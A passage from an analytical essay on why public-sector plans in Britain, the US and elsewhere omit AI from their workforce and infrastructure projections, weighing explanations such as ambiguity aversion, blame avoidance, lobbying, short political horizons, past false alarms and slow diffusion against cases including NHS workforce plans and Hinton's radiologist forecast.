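Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), whose forecasts the Treasury uses, was more cautious. The OBR wrote in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October budget, that AI "is widely expected to boost future productivity growth", but it kept its earlier judgement that underlying growth in total factor productivity would reach 0.8 per cent in 2030.

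The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had looked for signs of AI in individual industries. Output per worker in information and communication grew by 7.6 per cent a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, up from 5.6 per cent before the pandemic. In professional and scientific services it grew by 3.7 per cent, up from 1.1 per cent. But growth in hotels and restaurants rose almost as much, which is hard to attribute to AI, and growth in finance fell from 2.5 to 0.3 per cent. The OBR promised to keep monitoring the evidence but did not say what would change its view.

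The OBR is cautious partly because its forecast ends before most of the gains it thinks AI could bring. It has estimated that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth over the next decade, but mostly in the second half, according to AllMind's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour*, an automated news summary. Its October forecast ends in 2031/32. Counting the gains too early would also encourage a chancellor to spend money that might never arrive. If productivity growth is half a percentage point lower than the OBR expects, annual government borrowing could be £40 billion higher.

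Private forecasters have less to lose. Ingham (2026), in *EY lifts UK growth forecast to 1.6 per cent on AI investment*, reports that the accountancy firm EY, which also sells advice on adopting AI, raised its forecast for 2026 from 0.9 per cent and thinks AI could add £50 billion to the economy by 2030. The OBR expected growth of about 1.25 per cent this year.

Little of this reaches plans for individual sectors. The OBR sends its economic figures to departments so that they can forecast taxes and spending. British transport planners use its growth figures to project incomes, and the teacher-workforce modellers use official forecasts of pay, but the NHS modellers chose their own productivity rates for health care. If the hypothetical health ministry copied CBO's entire allowance for AI, its productivity assumption would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent a year, and the number of radiologists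 it needs after fifteen years would fall from about 1,340 to 1,320. Inherited forecasts therefore explain very little of why workforce plans leave out transformative technology, and only somewhat more of why road plans do.

### Aversion to uncertainty

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg asked his readers to imagine two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. No belief about the second urn can justify both choices. Preferring the first urn for red implies that red is less than 50 per cent likely in the second, and preferring it for black implies the same for black, but the two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion, and later experiments confirmed that it is common.

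Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found in 1995 that people's aversion to bets with unknown odds shrinks or disappears when they judge such a bet on its own. The aversion should therefore be strong when a plan puts a guess about AI next to a population forecast based on decades of records.

Unlike someone choosing between the urns, a planner can't choose the first one. AI will affect patients in 2041 whether or not the ministry's model includes it, so a planner who leaves it out still faces the uncertainty but no longer sees it.

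The economist Charles Manski calls the result "incredible certitude". His best-known example is CBO's 2010 estimate that the health reform then before Congress would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The reform would change how millions of people got insurance, and nobody could predict precisely how they and their employers would respond, but legislators debated a single figure. Manski wanted CBO to publish a range. He had often heard that politicians could not cope with one, but he thought this underestimated them.

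Budget offices now report uncertainty more, as Manski asked. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that the economy will grow by 0.5 to 3.9 per cent this year. The OBR has published probability ranges since its first forecast in 2010, according to its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), and its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) warns readers to place only "limited confidence" in its central forecast. Manski's criticism now applies better to sectoral plans, such as the 2023 NHS plan with its narrow range for nurses.

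But publishing a range doesn't solve the problem for a technology without precedent. The OBR bases its ranges on its past errors and assumes that future errors will be similar. The upper end of CBO's likely range for average economic growth up to 2036, including inflation, is 5.1 per cent a year. With inflation at 2 per cent, Moll and Imas's baseline growth rate would be outside that range.

CBO also tested four alternative scenarios in April, all of which make the deficit larger. They would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to a ten-year total of $24.4 trillion (CBO, 2026). Legislators can't use them to see what would happen if AI raised growth by a whole percentage point. This gap is odd because CBO had called even the direction of AI's effect on the budget uncertain in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*.

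A core scenario can also hide an unlikely but enormous change without anyone being timid. CBO (2026) explains that it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Suppose there is an 86 per cent chance that AI makes the economy 1 per cent larger by 2036 and a 14 per cent chance that it makes it 30 per cent larger. The middle outcome is 1 per cent, but the average is

0.86 × 1% + 0.14 × 30% ≈ 5%

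A forecaster who honestly reports the median will publish a figure one-fifth as large as the mean, and a ministry that copies that figure won't learn that a larger change is possible.

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the British political scientist Christopher Hood argues that officials arrange their work to avoid blame, because people react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. Officials may follow a written procedure, do what everyone else does, or stay away from the risky activity. A planner who extends past trends can use all these defences. If the trend breaks, every other planner will have been wrong too, whereas someone who cut nurse training because of AI would have to explain the decision alone.

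If Hood is right, planners will discuss AI in the text of their plans, which commits them to nothing, and leave it out of the figures. The 2023 NHS plan, Missouri's draft and most of the American regional plans fit this description. Guerra's 2014 interviews are the best direct evidence, because the planners he interviewed expected large effects and still left them out of their plans.

Hood's argument also implies that planners should be more willing to use a figure when somebody else takes responsibility for it. The British transport department supplied such figures in 2022, but reviewers have found no decision that the figures changed. That counts slightly against the explanation.

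The British government did act on uncertain forecasts of flood damage, but damage rose in every scenario. Self-driving cars, by contrast, might make a planned motorway lane either more or less useful. Planners seem able to tolerate uncertainty about the size of a change when they know its direction.

The leaked NHS draft is the case that most clearly doesn't fit Hood's explanation, fear of blame, because officials relied on AI while its effect on nursing was still unknown. Hood could reply that they feared being blamed for an unaffordable workforce more than for relying on AI, and they may have. But if fear of blame can explain both leaving AI out and relying on it, it does little to predict which officials will do.

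### Lobbying

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. The owners and workers of a tank plant will fight to keep it open, while no single taxpayer would gain enough from closing it to campaign for that. People who would benefit from a new technology may not know yet that they would. Olson's theory therefore predicts that government plans will keep old equipment and old jobs.

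American defence fits this explanation best. Congress paid for tank upgrades that the Army had not requested and blocked the retirement of the A-10 for more than a decade. In both cases, legislators overruled planners who wanted to change course.

Technology companies also have a lot at stake, so they push governments to include new technology in their plans. Microsoft urged New Zealand's officials to write about AI, but the officials chose another subject. Estonia's government designed its school programme in partnership with technology companies. There is no public evidence that companies persuaded NHS officials to rely on AI in their draft, but they may still have had influence, since most lobbying happens in private.

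Lobbying better explains why governments struggle to carry out a change than why planners never propose one. Health unions attacked AI after newspapers reported that officials intended to rely on it. Nothing suggests that the unions had kept AI out of the 2023 plan, and they had been arguing for more staff long before that plan. In transport, a regional plan cancelled nothing because of self-driving cars, so no one had much reason to lobby against them.

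### Short political horizons

The best evidence that voters discourage preparation comes from disasters. In a 2009 paper, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal spending in American counties with presidential election results. A dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage, but voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster and not for preparedness, which gives politicians who want to be re-elected a reason to delay spending until a disaster happens.

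*An Old Challenge in the New Era* (Hoskins, 2025) applies a similar argument to AI in British public services. Politicians can claim credit for announcing a visible new project, particularly before an election. They get much less credit for improving records, training buyers or learning from failure, even though AI is unlikely to raise productivity without that work.

Short horizons therefore lead ministers to leave a technology out of a plan when preparing for it costs money now. They also give ministers a reason to include AI when its expected savings reduce this year's budget and any shortage would appear under a successor. The leaked NHS draft fits the second case, because slower growth in staff numbers saves money immediately and, if AI disappoints, the shortage will be worst in the 2030s. The government had also made cuts that fell heavily on the digital specialists needed to make the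 technology work.

Other cases count against the idea that elections are the main obstacle. English ministers accepted a curriculum whose last new exams will arrive in 2032, well after the next general election. General Berger gave up the Marines' tanks years before their replacements were ready, and took the criticism himself. New Zealand comes close to an experiment, because the law there let officials choose the subjects of their briefings independently of ministers and required them to think about the long term. If elections were the main obstacle, these officials should have written about AI often, but they treated digital technology of any kind as a driver of change in only a few briefings.

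### Past false alarms

There is good evidence outside government planning for the explanation that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more Americans in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false, presumably because people had learned to ignore the sirens. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate, which is a typical difference, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths.

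Hoskins thinks failed technology projects can stop British public bodies from even trying new ones. Hoskins recalls that the costs of an earlier NHS computing programme reportedly overran by more than 440 per cent. An official assessment gave only 9 per cent of current major IT upgrades a high likelihood of success. Hoskins's example of a public body not trying is the Police National Computer, which went live in 1974 and is still running. The example is not decisive, since police forces may also have kept the computer because nobody would pay for a new one.

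American transport planners left self-driving vehicles out of their plans in 2014, two years before Ford and Lyft made the predictions that failed. Those failures therefore cannot explain the original omission, though they may help to explain why plans remained cautious after 2020.

British ministers have not acted as if too many false alarms had made them sceptical, either. The Treasury announced in 2025 that departments would find almost £14 billion a year in efficiencies, largely through AI and digital technology. The NHS, which had one of the most expensive failed technology programmes, called its 2023 productivity target "highly ambitious" and adopted it anyway. Ministers rarely stay in post long enough to remember the last programme. Career planners might remember it, but in the published interviews no interviewer asks them about it directly.

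### Slow diffusion as a reason to wait

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for patience in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use those products, and reorganising industries around them. AI companies mainly control the first step. The others depend on laws, habits, training and old equipment, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to take decades.

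The main precedent is the electrification of factories. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big improvement came about forty years after the first power stations opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work. Hospitals that add scan-reading software without changing how they work may be making the same mistake.

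Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where errors can kill. Epic, an American company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool performed well in Epic's own tests, but when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their patients, it missed two-thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. A hospital can discover such failures only by testing the software on its own patients, which takes time.

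Hoskins describes another cause of delay. If police officers use AI to write witness statements faster but less accurately, prosecutors and courts have to spend longer checking them, and the whole service may slow down. Speeding up one step helps only if that step was holding up the others, so faster scan-reading would do little for patients who then wait months for an operation.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the explanation that AI's effects are slow. The OBR reports that 30 per cent of British businesses used some form of AI in September, twice the share of two years earlier, but a firm can count as a user if just one of its teams has a chatbot. Over the eighteen months to mid-2026, output per worker rose by 1.5 per cent a year in health and social work and fell by 1.7 per cent a year in education.

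A good objection to the comparison with electric motors is that AI can help with its own adoption, whereas motors couldn't help to redesign a factory. AI can write the software that connects it to an old record system, draft the new procedures and train the staff. If it does these jobs well, the later steps could take years instead of decades. Clinical trials, changes in the law and union negotiations would be harder to speed up.

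Slow diffusion is also a poor reason to leave AI out of a long-term plan. A change that takes twenty or thirty years will still arrive within the career of a doctor who starts training now and the service life of a submarine. Narayanan and Kapoor give planners a reason not to rush, but a ministry that accepted their view would include gradual change in its figures.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

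In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. He expected software to read scans better than radiologists within five years, but allowed that it might take ten. He had good reason to expect progress. Hoskins cites a 2018 study in which software correctly classified 95 per cent of suspected lung cancers on scans, and radiologists 83 per cent.

Demand for radiologists has grown over the past ten years. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and average pay had risen to about $520,000, some 48 per cent more than in 2015. British hospitals had about 30 per cent fewer radiologists than they needed in 2024. Hinton later told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

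His correction identifies the main mistake. A study in Vancouver found that radiologists spent only about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as carrying out procedures, advising other doctors and teaching. If software took over all the interpretation and nothing else changed, the work each radiologist could handle would increase by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56

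Spread over ten years, this is productivity growth of 4.6 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary for health care, but hospitals would still need as many radiologists if doctors also ordered 4.6 per cent more scans each year. In reality, much of the software handled narrow tasks, and a doctor still had to check the scan.

If the invented health ministry had stopped training radiologists in 2017, as Hinton advised, it would have lost 40 new radiologists a year from 2022, or 200 out of 1,000 by the end of 2026. If it restarted training now, the next trainees would begin in 2027 and qualify in 2032, by which time the ministry would have lost ten yearly groups, or 400 radiologists.

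The planners who ignored Hinton were right, but his forecast was too early and could still come true, so their success is a weaker guide to the choice they face today. A radiologist who started training in 2017 has already done several years of useful work. One who starts in 2027 may work into the 2070s, alongside software that will have had another half-century to improve.

### Where waiting is safe

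The usual reply to the case for patience is that waiting is safe only if a ministry can respond before the change does serious damage. Flood planners use this rule to set decision dates. Under it, a hospital can wait for good evidence before buying software, but the government has much less time to decide how many medical students to admit.

If ministries left technology out because they thought they could safely wait, the omissions should be mostly in plans they can correct quickly. England's teacher training targets, which officials recalculate every year, fit this explanation. But the 2023 NHS plan did not adjust its expansion of medical schools for AI, and the British submarine plan has no public scenario in which submarines become easier to detect. Across the cases, how quickly a plan could be corrected seems to have had little effect on whether planners included the technology.

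A ministry that chooses to wait would also normally record what it is waiting for, as the Environment Agency did for the Thames by setting thresholds and scheduling reviews every five years. None of the health, transport or education plans that left out a technology includes anything similar. In several cases there were good reasons to wait, but there is little sign that they guided the planners.

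### Comparing the explanations with the cases

In the table, "fit" means the planners or politicians behaved as the explanation predicts, and "misfit" means they did the opposite. "No evidence" means the public record does not support a judgement either way.

| Case | Mandate boundaries | Aversion to uncertainty | Lobbying | Short political horizons | Past false alarms | Justified waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
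| American regional plans, 2014 | Fit | Fit | No evidence | No evidence | Misfit | Fit |
| NHS workforce plan, 2023 | Misfit | Fit | No evidence | No evidence | Misfit | Misfit |
| Leaked NHS draft, 2026 | Misfit | Misfit | No evidence | Fit | Misfit | Misfit |
| Missouri's draft, 2026 | Misfit | Fit | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| England's curriculum review, 2025 | Fit | Fit | No evidence | Misfit | No evidence | Misfit |
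| Teacher training targets, 2026/27 | Fit | Fit | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Fit |
| New Zealand's first briefings | Fit | No evidence | No evidence | Misfit | No evidence | No evidence |
| US Marines, 2020 | Fit | Misfit | Misfit | Misfit | No evidence | Misfit |
| A-10 aircraft, from 2014 | No evidence | No evidence | Fit | Fit | No evidence | Fit |
| British submarines, 2026 | Misfit | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Misfit |

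Adding up the columns would be misleading, because these cases are not a random sample and some of the fits are weak. For example, American regional planners are marked as a "fit" for mandate boundaries because they could not make policy on self-driving cars, but several regions had started to model the cars anyway. Many cells lack evidence partly because researchers have interviewed planners about uncertainty far more often than about lobbying or past failures.

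Aversion to uncertainty and justified waiting are the hardest two explanations to tell apart, because a planner who dislikes unknown odds and one who has sensibly decided to wait would both mention the technology and leave their figures unchanged. Either could explain the teacher training targets and the American regional plans. The two are easier to tell apart in the 2023 NHS plan, because waiting was risky there and the planners still left AI out.

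Mandate boundaries and aversion to uncertainty are also hard to tell apart inside an organisation. The education modellers may have left AI out because another team was responsible for it or because they had no reliable number to enter. Both are probably true, and each makes the other worse. For example, a team that is not responsible for AI has no reason to look for a number.

Legislators who wanted to protect jobs, win the next election or keep a useful aircraft would all have voted the same way on the A-10. A minister focused on the short term, one who had run out of money and one who sincerely expected AI to work would all have made the same choice in the NHS draft.

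A fairly simple experiment could distinguish some of these motives. Researchers could ask a group of planning teams to draft a plan, and give half of them an official range for AI's effect on their staffing needs. Planners who had left AI out because they lacked a defensible number would use the range. Those who considered it somebody else's job would mostly ignore it. Those who had good reasons to wait would use it for decisions with long lead times and postpone the others.
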